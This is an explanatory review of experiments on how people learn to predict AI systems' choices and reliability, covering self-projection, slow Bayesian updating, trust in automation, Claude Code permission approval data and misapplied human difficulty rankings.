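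The feedback was more relevant in the Bonn study. Students there learned how people had voted on the question they were about to answer, whereas Krueger and Clement's students learned the true answer to one question and then had to answer an unrelated one. That explains why feedback failed in the poetry and spiders experiment.

It doesn't explain the sandwich-board result, where students heard about twenty people facing the same choice and still held on to their own view. Engelmann and Strobel's explanation, visibility, doesn't explain it either, because Krueger and Clement stated the information plainly. But the twenty people in Krueger and Clement's study were imaginary, and a student had no way to know if they were typical, whereas the votes in Bonn were real and came from students in the same room. An accurate estimate also paid 15 euros in Bonn and nothing at Brown.

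Payment alone didn't remove the bias, since the Bonn students who had to work out the votes were offered the same reward and still projected strongly. It may still have helped the others take the information seriously. Every version of the experiment included payment, so the results can't separate its effect from that of the information. Most plausibly, people set their own preferences aside when they have credible evidence about the exact choice, can see it without effort, and have some reason to use it.

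Chatbot users rarely have all of these at once. Most of their questions are new, so what they learn from one answer is closer to the feedback on poetry than to the votes in Bonn. The assistant's attitude to risk may be implicit in a savings plan it drew up, much as the votes were implicit in the students' earnings, but a user reading the plan for other reasons may not notice it.

Eliminating projection also didn't make the students more accurate. Ten of the 48 who had to infer the votes got the exact number right, compared with six of the 48 who saw them, and the first group's average error was slightly smaller. The students who saw the votes seem to have relied too heavily on a sample of three. Similarly, if AI users projected less, that alone wouldn't show that they had learned to predict the model.

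### Learning someone's tastes one choice at a time

Other experiments let people watch a particular person, which is closer to using one assistant for a long time. In *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* (Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), 31 hungry participants first bid on snacks to reveal their own tastes, then had to learn which snack another person had chosen in each of 20 pairs. Each pair came up 30 times, for a total of 600 trials. Participants earned a penny for each right guess, and after every guess a box marked one snack as the right answer, but the box was correct only 80 percent of the time.

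The researchers modelled a participant's first guess about a pair as

P(partner chose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × Δv))

where Δv is how much more the participant bid for A than for B, and β is how strongly their own tastes shape the guess. If β is zero, the participant starts at 50 percent whatever they like. Each piece of feedback then changes the odds by a factor of 0.8/0.2, or four. Someone who begins 80 percent sure that the partner shares their love of Twix should fall to 50 percent after one signal to the contrary and to 20 percent after two. After three they should be about 94 percent sure that the partner chose the other snack. An ideal learner would therefore drop a wrong first guess within a few trials.

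The participants didn't fully drop theirs. They made more errors about snacks where the partner's taste differed from their own. This gap in errors was largest early on but was still present in the last ten trials for each pair. By then their scores had stopped improving, so more practice would probably not have closed the gap.

To account for this, Tarantola and colleagues added a second way for people's own tastes to matter. In their model, noisy evidence builds up on each trial until it reaches the threshold for one of the two answers, and the starting point is closer to the threshold for the snack the participant likes. This bias in the starting point doesn't fade as feedback comes in, unlike the first guess about the partner. A participant who knows that the partner prefers the other snack may therefore still sometimes pick their own favourite by mistake. The model with both influences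 predicted choices and response times better than models with only one or neither.

Both influences helped on average. In simulations with the participants' real tastes, starting from one's own preference raised accuracy by up to 7.2 percentage points on the first trial, but the advantage almost disappeared once learning levelled off. The head start added 1.2 points at first and 0.2 later. Projection helped because people's tastes in snacks overlap. When the researchers gave the simulated partners random tastes, it lowered accuracy. It would also lower users' accuracy in predicting a model whose choices are unrelated to their own, although the loss would be small with feedback this regular.

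The study also bears on whether people project because they imagine a human on the other side. Another 30 participants did the same task without being told that the answers were someone's choices. They only had to learn which snack was correct, and their own tastes misled them in much the same way. Some of what looks like users projecting themselves onto a chatbot may therefore be a more general pull towards options they like, which would persist even if they never thought of the chatbot as a person. However, no participant knowingly predicted a computer, so the study doesn't test this directly.

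The people who knew they were learning about a person did have an advantage on the first trial, before any feedback, because they used what they knew about which snacks are popular. Chatbot users would have a similar advantage if they knew how models in general tend to choose, but few do.

### When the learner changes too

*Behavioral contagion during learning about another agent's risk-preferences* (Suzuki, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) adds a complication, because participants' own attitude to risk moved towards a peer's while they were learning about it. In some trials, participants chose for themselves whether to gamble. In others, they watched the peer decide or predicted what the peer would do. Brain scans linked the shift to how participants registered the riskiness of a gamble, and showed no comparable change in how they registered its average payoff.

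The study had 24 volunteers, and the peer was a computer algorithm trained to behave like a human peer, according to Caltech, where the researchers worked. People can evidently learn something about a program's attitude to risk by watching it, at least when the program imitates a person. This doesn't show whether they learn as readily from a program they think of as a machine.

A follow-up, *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* (2026), found that people tended to shift more towards those whose preferences differed from their own. It also suggests that cautious examples influence people more than bold ones, though this difference didn't appear for ambiguity, meaning gambles with unknown odds.

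If assistants influence their users in this way, long experience could make users' predictions more accurate without teaching them anything about the assistant. Someone who has followed a cautious assistant's advice for a year may have become cautious, and would then predict it well by asking what they would do themselves. A researcher who found a strong link between this user's choices and forecasts might call it self-projection, when in fact the assistant had changed the user's choices. To distinguish the two explanations, a study would need to measure people's preferences before they start using the model.

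First guesses about strangers can also be off in a consistent direction. In *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others* (2025), participants predicted that two partners they knew nothing about would make riskier choices than the participants themselves would. The result only just reached statistical significance, but it resembles the first wager in He and colleagues' experiment, where people expected GPT-4o to stake slightly more than they did. That small difference may reflect how people see others in general more than how they see AI.

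### Confidence in long relationships

The snack and gambling tasks last about an hour and supply constant evidence. People who have known each other for years have seen far more of each other's behaviour, but nobody has been telling them whether their guesses were right. In *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception* (1997), the psychologists William Swann and Michael Gill found that people in longer and more involved relationships were more confident in their impressions of their partners, but no more accurate. They argue that time together gives people a richer and more coherent picture of a partner, and that this richness makes the picture feel true whether or not it is.

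A regular chatbot user also builds up a detailed picture of the model from remembered conversations and favourite phrases. If confidence grows from that material, it could rise with use even if the user predicted the model's choices no better than a newcomer. The analogy is limited because couples influence each other and have reasons to think well of their partners that may not apply to software. But it still gives researchers reason to treat experienced users' claims to know how a model thinks as weak evidence that they do.

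### Do people project less onto algorithms?

The strongest evidence against treating chatbots like other people in this respect comes from *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022). Participants rated how well they understood how a judge or an algorithm assesses whether a prisoner would reoffend if released. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Other participants had to explain the process in detail before rating it, and their averages were 3.22 and 3.03. Explaining the process thus removed most of the difference in how well people felt they understood the judge and the algorithm. Results were similar when the human was a recruiter or a radiologist, though people still felt they understood the recruiter somewhat better than the algorithm after explaining.

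To test whether projection was the cause, the researchers changed how well participants thought they could do the job themselves. They told some that ordinary people find it easy to judge who will reoffend, and others that it is very hard. Hearing that it was easy increased participants' false sense of understanding the judge, but not their false sense of understanding the algorithm. Participants' ratings of how well they understood their own reasoning also correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than with those for the algorithm (0.48).

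In a further experiment, participants wrote about how they differed from a radiologist or from an algorithm. This reduced their illusion of understanding the radiologist by about two-thirds but had no reliable effect on their illusion of understanding the algorithm, presumably because they already thought of the algorithm as different from themselves.

These results conflict with He and colleagues' finding that people projected onto GPT-4o almost as much as onto other people, but the two studies measured different things. Bonezzi and colleagues asked people how well they felt they understood a decision process and never asked them to predict a decision. A person can feel that they don't understand an algorithm and still predict that it will choose the same number they would.

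The algorithm in the parole experiments also differed from a chatbot, since it was software that scores a defendant's risk and doesn't hold conversations. Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people project less onto things that seem less like themselves. By that reasoning, a chatbot that writes fluent advice in the first person should attract more projection than a scoring program, and perhaps nearly as much as a judge. People also still used themselves as a guide to the algorithm. The correlation of 0.48 is substantial, although part of it may only reflect a habit of ticking high or low numbers.

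If projection depends on similarity, experience could reduce it by showing users how a chatbot differs from them. But knowing those differences would not be enough to predict what the chatbot will do. The participants who wrote about their differences from a radiologist felt that they understood radiologists less, but they had learned nothing about how radiologists read scans.

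## Does repeated use bring trust into line with a system's reliability?

Engineers and psychologists studied how people learn about machines long before chatbots existed. Most asked whether users learn how often a machine is right, which is a question about capability. Their findings still matter for decision tendencies because they show how people learn from repeated use under good conditions, where users are told whether each answer was right. If users learn slowly with that feedback, they are unlikely to learn faster without it.

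### From autopilots to assistants

Accidents prompted some of the early interest in trust in automation. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. After the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call it misuse when people rely on a machine inappropriately, and disuse when they reject its capabilities.

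The pilots and the ship's crew were professionals, so working with a machine evidently doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of it. But accidents are a biased sample, because investigators don't write reports about voyages on which the crew trusted the navigation system and it worked.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where that person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. A pilot may trust an autopilot but still fly by hand because switching it on would take too long. Trust therefore influences reliance but doesn't determine it, so an observer can't infer a user's beliefs directly from reliance alone.

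They also describe functional specificity, which is how far a person's trust distinguishes between a machine's different functions. This matters even more for a chatbot that corrects grammar, plans holidays and gives financial advice in the same window than it did for an autopilot with several modes.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) explains that later researchers divided trust into dispositional, situational and learned components. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines, situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. Only learned trust could make a long-time user better calibrated than a newcomer. Yet fifteen years after Lee and See's review, the automated driving study *The more you know* (2019) still described research on the psychological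 processes behind calibration as rather scarce.

### How far should one answer move a belief?

To say that people learn too slowly, researchers need a standard for how fast they ought to learn. Biswas and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which combines what someone believed before with what they have just seen. For a system that is either right or wrong each time, the rule reduces to a simple formula:

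new belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the accuracy the user initially expected, c is the number of correct answers since then, and f is the number of failures. S is the strength of that initial expectation, measured in imaginary past observations (pseudo-counts).

Suppose a user expects a grammar checker to be right 70 percent of the time and holds that belief with a strength of 10, as if they had already seen seven right answers and three wrong ones. If the first real answer is wrong, the belief should drop to 7/11, or about 64 percent. If three of the first ten real answers are right, it should end at (7 + 3)/20, or 50 percent.

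A user with the same expectation but a strength of only 2 should end at about 37 percent after the same ten answers, and one with a strength of 40 should end at 62 percent. So a belief that barely moves may be perfectly sensible, if the person has good reason to hold it firmly. (The formula for estimating other people's choices from one's own, (k + 1)/(n + 2), is the same rule with a starting belief of one-half and a strength of 2.)

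Biswas and colleagues therefore measured indirectly how firmly people held their beliefs. Before each task, participants said what they would believe if the assistant's next answer was correct and what they would believe if it was wrong. According to the formula, the gap between those two replies is 1/(S + 1), where S is the strength of the belief. Someone who would move to about 73 percent after a correct answer and 64 percent after a wrong one has a gap of 9 points, which gives a strength of about 10.

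### Half speed

In the experiment, 240 American participants used a simulated assistant with scripted answers. Each person did ten rounds of three tasks, in random order. The assistant was right 30 percent of the time when judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60 percent when planning a day's travel, and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. In every round, participants either answered on their own or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

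This is about as much feedback as a user could hope for. Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula prescribes. The estimated revision was 0.52 of the Bayesian step for people whose replies about strength passed strict checks, and between 0.47 and 0.49 under looser rules. The user in the example would finish with an estimate of about 60 percent for a grammar checker that is right 30 percent of the time.

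Participants adjusted about half as much as their own replies, the main source of the benchmark, had implied they would. Perhaps they overestimated how much a single answer would impress them, which is easy to do when imagining it. The grammar task was also strange because each sentence was either correct or not. An assistant that was right 30 percent of the time therefore did worse than a coin flip, and a user could have done well by believing the opposite of every answer. Participants may reasonably have been slow to accept that a tool could be that bad.

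Slow updating also preserves differences between users. Each point on a five-point measure of general trust in automation went with an opening belief about 8 points higher, so two users who differ by two points on that measure would start with beliefs about 17 points apart. If their opening beliefs have a strength of 10, ten rounds of identical evidence should halve that gap. If they update at half the expected speed, about three-quarters of it would remain.

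People who rated their own AI literacy higher also started out more optimistic, regardless of the task. In the grammar task, that optimism made their initial expectations less accurate.

### Reports that never moved

Users who correct their estimates by half the needed amount on average may differ widely in how much each one corrects. If ten users each ought to lower their estimate by 6 points, an average drop of 3 could mean that all ten lowered it by 3, or that five lowered it by 6 and the other five didn't change it.

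In August 2026, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalyzed their earlier data in *The Belief Update Gate*. They found that 67.3 percent of reported beliefs didn't change after feedback, and 76.4 percent changed by less than five points. The beliefs that did change moved, on average, by 0.95 of the change Bayes' rule prescribes.

The 0.95 figure covers only the reports that moved. The researchers warn that this selection leaves out the smallest responses and so makes people look more responsive than they are. The figure therefore doesn't show that people follow Bayesian reasoning almost perfectly whenever they update.

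Participants who repeated their previous estimate may still have changed their minds. By the tenth round, a user with a starting strength of 10 who believes the assistant is right half the time should raise that figure by only 2.5 percentage points after a correct answer. Someone who answers in multiples of five or ten may not report so small a change. Participants also had to give the same kind of estimate thirty times, and some may have got tired of moving the slider.

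However, rounding can't easily explain everything, because small changes add up. A user who rounds to the nearest ten should eventually jump from 60 to 50 if the failures continue. Yet some participants never changed a report in all thirty rounds. Their feedback differed from their expectations by almost the same amount, on average, as everyone else's. They began and ended each task about 30 points from the assistant's true accuracy, while the others went from about 31 points away to 21.

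That last pair of figures is probably the clearest evidence on whether experience with feedback improves calibration. For most people it did, and ten rounds removed about a third of the error. A drop of that size is encouraging, given how slow the updating looked.

Whether people revise their beliefs slowly or not at all matters for long-term users. Enough practice would bring most people's beliefs near the truth if everyone learned at half speed, but if some people hardly revise their beliefs at all, it would help only the rest. A completely flat path best described 36 percent of the ten-round sequences that the researchers could classify, though such labels are often wrong with so few rounds. Many participants whose beliefs looked flat in one task revised them in another, so flatness doesn't seem to be a fixed trait. AI literacy and general trust in automation didn't predict whose path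 would be flat. Participants were more likely to change their reported belief the further the outcome was from it.

### Beliefs carried from one task to the next

Participants also carried some of their belief from one task into the next. Someone whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three points higher. The estimate is about four points with a simpler method that doesn't separately adjust for each person's general optimism.

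Chance decided whether someone had just used the assistant at its best or at its worst, and its accuracy in that task predicted what they believed about it at the start of the next. This link disappeared once the researchers accounted for what the participant had come to believe. That is what one would expect if performance in one task changed people's general impression of the assistant and they carried that impression into the next. With only three tasks per person, though, the statistics can't entirely rule out that optimists are just optimistic about everything.

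Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. In their experiment, users could not infer from good travel planning how well a system would answer questions about pictures. Outside the laboratory, though, a more capable model tends to be better at many things, so a user who has seen it do one task well has some reason to expect more of it in another. Whether a carry-over of three or four points in ten is too much depends on how closely the model's abilities are correlated, which few users know.

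The same habit seems riskier when users try to predict a model's decision tendencies, because in Fish and colleagues' tests, a model's lottery choices didn't predict how risky its advice was.

### Experience without the answers

Most people who use AI don't see the correct answer after every response. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) ran an experiment closer to this situation in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here whatever produces the AI's recommendations). They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each, one at a time. Participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely over" or "more likely under", and could then revise their estimate. They moved on to the next face without learning the person's age.

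Half of the participants started with no information about the AI's accuracy. After 160 rounds, they guessed on average that it had been right 67 percent of the time; the true figure was 76 percent. The amount they revised their estimates in response to the AI did not change over the experiment.

Without the true ages, a participant could judge the AI mainly by whether it agreed with them. Participants' first estimates fell on the correct side of 50 percent for only 62 percent of the faces. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the two would have agreed about 56 percent of the time, and the AI would have seemed much less accurate than it was. Some faces were probably hard for both, which would raise that figure. Either way, participants were wrong too often for agreement with them to be a good guide to the AI's accuracy, and seeing more faces would not change that.

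Telling participants how accurate the AI was helped only modestly. The other half of the participants read that it was right about 76 percent of the time, and they saw its success rates for people over and under 21 with each recommendation. At the end, their average guess at its accuracy was 68 percent. Their individual guesses were less scattered than those of participants who weren't told, with a typical error of 14 points instead of 18. But the two groups revised their estimates of people's ages in much the same way.

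Participants gave the AI too much weight when it flatly contradicted them and too little when they were unsure and most needed help. When they were nearly certain that someone was under 21 and the AI disagreed, their estimate of the chance that the person was over 21 rose on average from 2.5 percent to 32 percent. The AI classified 83 percent of the people over 21 as "over," along with 30 percent of those under 21. If its errors were independent of the participants' own, Bayes' rule would have raised the estimate from 2.5 percent to only about 7 percent. By the same calculation, participants who started near 45 percent should have risen to about 69 percent when the AI classified the person as "over," but they typically moved by only 8 points.

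### Errors and track records

Two further experiments showed people a record of past performance all at once, or nearly so. In the first, 577 Americans watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and saw it fail one, three or five times. They then bid to use it on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports average bids of 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

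Someone who cared only about average winnings and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on that rate. The actual bids fell in the same order, but the gap between the highest and lowest was less than a third as large. Participants may have bid low because they disliked risk, or because some doubted they could write the tool's instructions, which they had to do themselves. Still, people who saw a tool fail half the time valued it only a little less than those who saw it fail once in ten attempts, which fits the idea that beliefs move too little.

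The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones. AI systems often fail at things people find simple, and a tool that draws seven boxes correctly but then fails to draw three should look less predictable. Earlier work, including Raux and Dreyfuss's, had found this sort of effect on estimates of accuracy. But the bids hardly differed, at 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. Participants did lower their rating of AI's general usefulness somewhat more after seeing it fail at easy diagrams, so they seem to have noticed the pattern without changing their bids in response.

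In the second experiment, people saw only a row of eight successes and failures and decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, 2025) gave 900 people the same 24 rows. One group believed the rows showed an AI's predictions of share prices, another believed they showed a person's, and a third believed they showed rolls of dice against a hidden threshold.

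To measure how strongly people responded to the record, the researchers paired each row of successes and failures with its mirror image, in which every success became a failure and every failure a success. Participants counted on the next AI prediction 56 percentage points more often after a mostly successful row than after its mirror image. The figure was 61 points for human forecasters and 30 for dice. The difference between AI and humans is small, and the researchers found it reliable with only one of their two methods. People also expected streaks to reverse with dice, but not with an AI or a person.

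So people learn from an AI's record almost as they would from a person's. But participants reacted most to the records that were probably the least informative, apparently because they attributed those records to ability. The dice threshold was fixed within each row, so six successes in eight rolls were good evidence of a low threshold and of more successes to come. Predictions of whether a share will rise tomorrow are seldom much better than guesses, whether a person or an AI makes them, so eight of them are very weak evidence of skill.

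### Users who did improve

Speech translation is a more hopeful example. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) asked 45 people to work through 16 short passages of spoken French with a machine's English translation. Participants could send any sentence to a professional translator before a separate program answered a question using only the English.

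The scoring penalized both carelessness and overcaution. A correct answer earned 12 points, minus an equal share for each sentence sent away. With four sentences, each one sent away took off 3 points, so sending all four left none. Participants lost 6 points if they missed the error that made the program fail. To do well, they had to predict which sentence the machine had got badly wrong.

Over the 16 passages, participants gradually came closer to the best possible score. Those with intermediate French improved fastest, while fluent speakers did well from the start. People with only basic French didn't improve by this measure, and gradually sent more sentences away to be safe. This difference suggests that the participants who improved weren't merely learning how to play the game, since people with basic French had the same practice with the same rules.

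Participants also learned some cues better than others. They got better at spotting unnatural or incomplete English and errors from noisy or similar-sounding speech. They were worst at using the topic, which would have been a very useful guide because most of the passages with serious errors were about sport and most of the sound ones were about science. Users can see a clumsy sentence in a single passage, but they have to keep track of many passages to notice a pattern across topics, and a decision tendency is more like that pattern.

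Han and colleagues also gave some participants a written transcript of the French and highlighted the likely errors for others. People who saw the highlighting got the most answers right, 70 percent compared with 65 percent for people with no help, but had the lowest total score because they sent away whatever the software had marked. The highlighting improved their answers without teaching them to predict the machine. Each group had just four to seven people at each level of French, so the comparison between kinds of help is only suggestive.

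People who knew some French showed some learning after 16 passages, while participants in the face experiment showed no visible learning after 160 faces. Much of this difference is probably because those who knew some French could spot errors by checking the translation against the original, whereas nobody in the face experiment could check a stranger's age.

### What approval rates can't show

The experiments last about an hour at most. The best figures on longer experience come from companies' records of how people use their products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. At the time, it asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically.

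People who had used the agent fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic suggests that people move from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, and that they may get better at judging when to step in.

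That may well be right, but the figures could be the same if nobody had learned to predict the agent. Anthropic notes that experienced users may give it harder tasks, which need more correction, and may also have found the setting that turns off the questions. Users also interrupt for different reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption is counted the same way whether the user foresaw a mistake or was surprised by the agent's last action.

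The people with 750 sessions are also unusual. The analysis covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions takes about five a day. Anyone who found the agent unpredictable and gave up is missing from that end of the graph.

The agent also changed over time. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have stepped in less because there was less to fix.

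An approval rate also doesn't show whether users approve the right requests. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times and three of the requests are dangerous. A user who understands the agent perfectly refuses those three and approves 97 percent. A user who refuses three at random has the same approval rate but will usually approve all three dangerous requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and suggests that many people click without reading. To test this, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

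After fifty harmless requests, the testers seem to have learned to stop checking. They were usually right to expect the next request to be safe, since most are, but this is the opposite of learning to tell a dangerous request from a safe one. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was using the results to argue for a new automatic check that blocks risky actions and makes most permission requests unnecessary. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to reconcile with the idea that more approvals mean better understanding.

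People were far more critical when the agent presented a plan, rejecting 39 percent of them. A plan contains choices the user may not want, such as which part to build first, whereas with a single command the user mostly has to judge whether it is safe. Reviewing plans may therefore be one of the few times when users regularly compare their own preferences with the model's. The rejection rate doesn't show whether they expected the disagreement.

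Reliance can also change when the user's view of the system stays the same. In the experiment with the scripted assistant, the odds that users let it answer were about 1.5 times as high when they believed it was 20 points more accurate, and about a quarter lower when they were 20 points more confident in themselves. Someone who starts delegating more after a year may have learned about the model or lost some confidence in their own work.

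Luck can have the same effect. After their 24 decisions, Herold and colleagues' participants learned how many they had got right and chose whether an AI or a person would supply one last row. The researchers had randomly assigned people to versions in which the most common answers turned out mostly right or mostly wrong. Of those who had been judging AI predictions, 65 percent stayed with AI after good results, compared with 47 percent after bad ones. Neither group had been better at judging the AI. A company that saw only the choices might have concluded that experience had taught one group to trust the AI and the other to doubt it.

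Future records from Claude Code will be even harder to interpret. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, so a new user who lets the agent work without approving each step may never have chosen to do so.

### No answer key for preferences

Biswas and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every round. They explain that without it, they couldn't have separated reactions to the assistant's performance from uncertainty about the task. Programmers get similar feedback at work because they can run the code. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, which could slow the growth of trust.

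A question of preference has no correct answer. The Bayesian formula works as well with counts of bold choices as with counts of right answers, but nothing prompts the user to count bold choices.

Suppose a user expects an assistant to take the bolder option 70 percent of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten choices, but the assistant actually does so only 10 percent of the time. After seeing twenty choices, two of them bold, an ideal learner would expect boldness 30 percent of the time. Someone who revises their estimate only half as much would expect it 50 percent of the time. If that person notices only one in four of the choices, because the rest are hidden in savings plans and draft emails, they would still expect it about 60 percent of the time.

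## How can a mistaken picture of a model survive long experience?

Slow learning alone only delays the correction. Even the inattentive user who expected boldness 70 percent of the time would close most of the gap to the true 10 percent after several hundred choices. A mistaken picture can last for years only if something else goes wrong. The user may interpret every choice through a wrong assumption, or may never see the choices that would prove them wrong. The assistant may also adapt until it partly fits what the user expected. Most experiments on this test what a model can do, and only some of their findings apply to what it prefers.

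### Generalising by human rules

Users can't test an assistant on everything, so they generalise from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people doing this. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task in standard AI tests, including law, arithmetic and moral philosophy.

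For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict, and people made more of them after wrong answers than after right ones. The researchers then used the small model to predict what people would expect of eight larger models, and compared those predictions with the larger models' actual answers. GPT-4 fitted expectations best of the eight for a user willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong, but worst for a user who insisted on 99 percent confidence.

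Their explanation is that a capable model creates false confidence. One model might do only arithmetic, while another does arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier. The second model can do more, but someone who sees it solve multivariable calculus will trust it with single-variable calculus too, and may end up with more wrong answers than a user of the first model. In a real case, Meta's Llama 2 correctly tracked who was playing where in a puzzle about a soccer team, then failed a nearly identical puzzle.

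GPT-4 came last, but the eight scores at the strictest threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and respondents saw one answer at a time, so the study describes first impressions rather than beliefs after months of use.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose a specific rule behind such impressions. People assume that an agent has a single level of ability and that tasks run from easy to hard. On that view, failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, and solving a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. This works reasonably well for schoolchildren taking a maths test. The mistake comes when people apply the human ranking of difficulty to a machine:

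difficulty assumed for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

If λ (lambda) is 1, the person assumes that exactly the same tasks are hard for AI as for people, and if it is 0, they correctly rank the tasks by how hard they are for AI.

To test this, the researchers gave 414 school maths problems to people and to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. ChatGPT solved 82 percent of them, and its success barely depended on how hard people found a problem. But the 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to solve about 90 percent of the problems that were easiest for people and 65 percent of the hardest. They also learned from its results as if it were a person. Seeing ChatGPT solve a problem raised their expectations more if people found that problem hard, and seeing it fail lowered them more if people found it easy.

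Whether this habit is a mistake depends on the model. Participants lowered their forecast for ChatGPT by about three points for every ten points of human difficulty. That was wrong for ChatGPT, but the performance of Google's Bard, which the researchers also tested, did fall by about that much. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call the habit a bias. A user with little information needs some starting assumption, and they point out that learning about each task separately could take much longer.

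### When the truth isn't among the options

A wrong first guess does no lasting harm if the user is willing to give it up. A misspecified belief can persist because it rests on an assumption the user never questions. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) explains that people with such beliefs do learn from data, but never consider the process that actually produced it. More data then leads them to the best of the wrong explanations they do consider.

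A person with a mistaken picture can settle into what economists call a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo (2014) introduced in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, the person does what is best given their belief, which may be false, and the belief explains the results of those actions better than any other belief they are willing to consider.

Dreyfuss and Raux apply this to a user who can give easy and hard maths problems either to people or to an AI. People solve 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones. The AI solves 66 percent of both. With ten problems of each kind, the expected number of correct answers is

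- AI for the hard problems only: 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4
- AI for everything: 6.6 + 6.6 = 13.2
- people for everything: 7.8 + 2.3 = 10.1
- AI for the easy problems only: 6.6 + 2.3 = 8.9

The best plan is to use the AI only for the hard problems. Yet a user who fully projects human difficulty can never settle on it. To see why, suppose the user thinks in terms of a formula common in exam scoring:

chance of solving a problem = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

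If human ability is set at 0, difficulties of −1.27 and 1.21 reproduce the human success rates. The user knows these difficulties, wrongly assumes they also apply to the AI, and estimates the AI's ability from its results.

| The user gives the AI | The user sees it solve | The user concludes that it solves | The user then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 66% of hard | 96% of easy | hands over the easy ones too |
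| Easy problems only | 66% of easy | 14% of hard | stops using it |
| Both | 66% of all problems | 90% of easy, 42% of hard | keeps using it for both |
| Neither | nothing | whatever the user thought before | keeps not using it |

Someone who tries the AI on hard problems is so impressed that they over-use it, while someone who tries it on easy problems gives up on it, though it would have nearly tripled their success on hard ones. The user in the third row has the most evidence and is still wrong about both kinds of problem. They expect the AI to solve 27 of 30 easy problems and see it solve about 20, but they never ask whether "easy" and "hard" mean something different for a machine.

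A real person probably would start to wonder after a while. How many do is a question for an experiment.

### Sixty decisions

Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment with these success rates. Participants saw 60 maths problems, half easy and half hard, with coloured borders showing the difficulty. For each problem they chose either a person or the AI, learned whether their choice had solved it, and earned three cents if it had. At the end they chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind, for a larger bonus.

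Half of the participants used an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half used the same AI, labeled a "black box" and described without human touches. The less human presentation was meant to make people less likely to assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for the AI.

Most participants in both groups made the best choice (55 percent with Morgan, the human-like AI, and 73 percent with the black box). But even after 60 decisions with immediate feedback, 34 percent of the Morgan group chose the AI for everything, including problems that people solve better, compared with 15 percent of the black-box group.

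Participants' stated beliefs support the hopeful reading. Before they started, those in the Morgan group thought on average that Morgan, the AI, would solve 89 percent of the easy problems and that people would solve 75 percent. By the end, their estimates were 71 percent for Morgan and 72 percent for people. The true figures were 66 and 78, so their estimate of the gap had moved more than half of the way to the truth. They also put Morgan at 70 percent on the hard problems, so on average they had almost stopped believing that problems harder for people are also harder for an AI.

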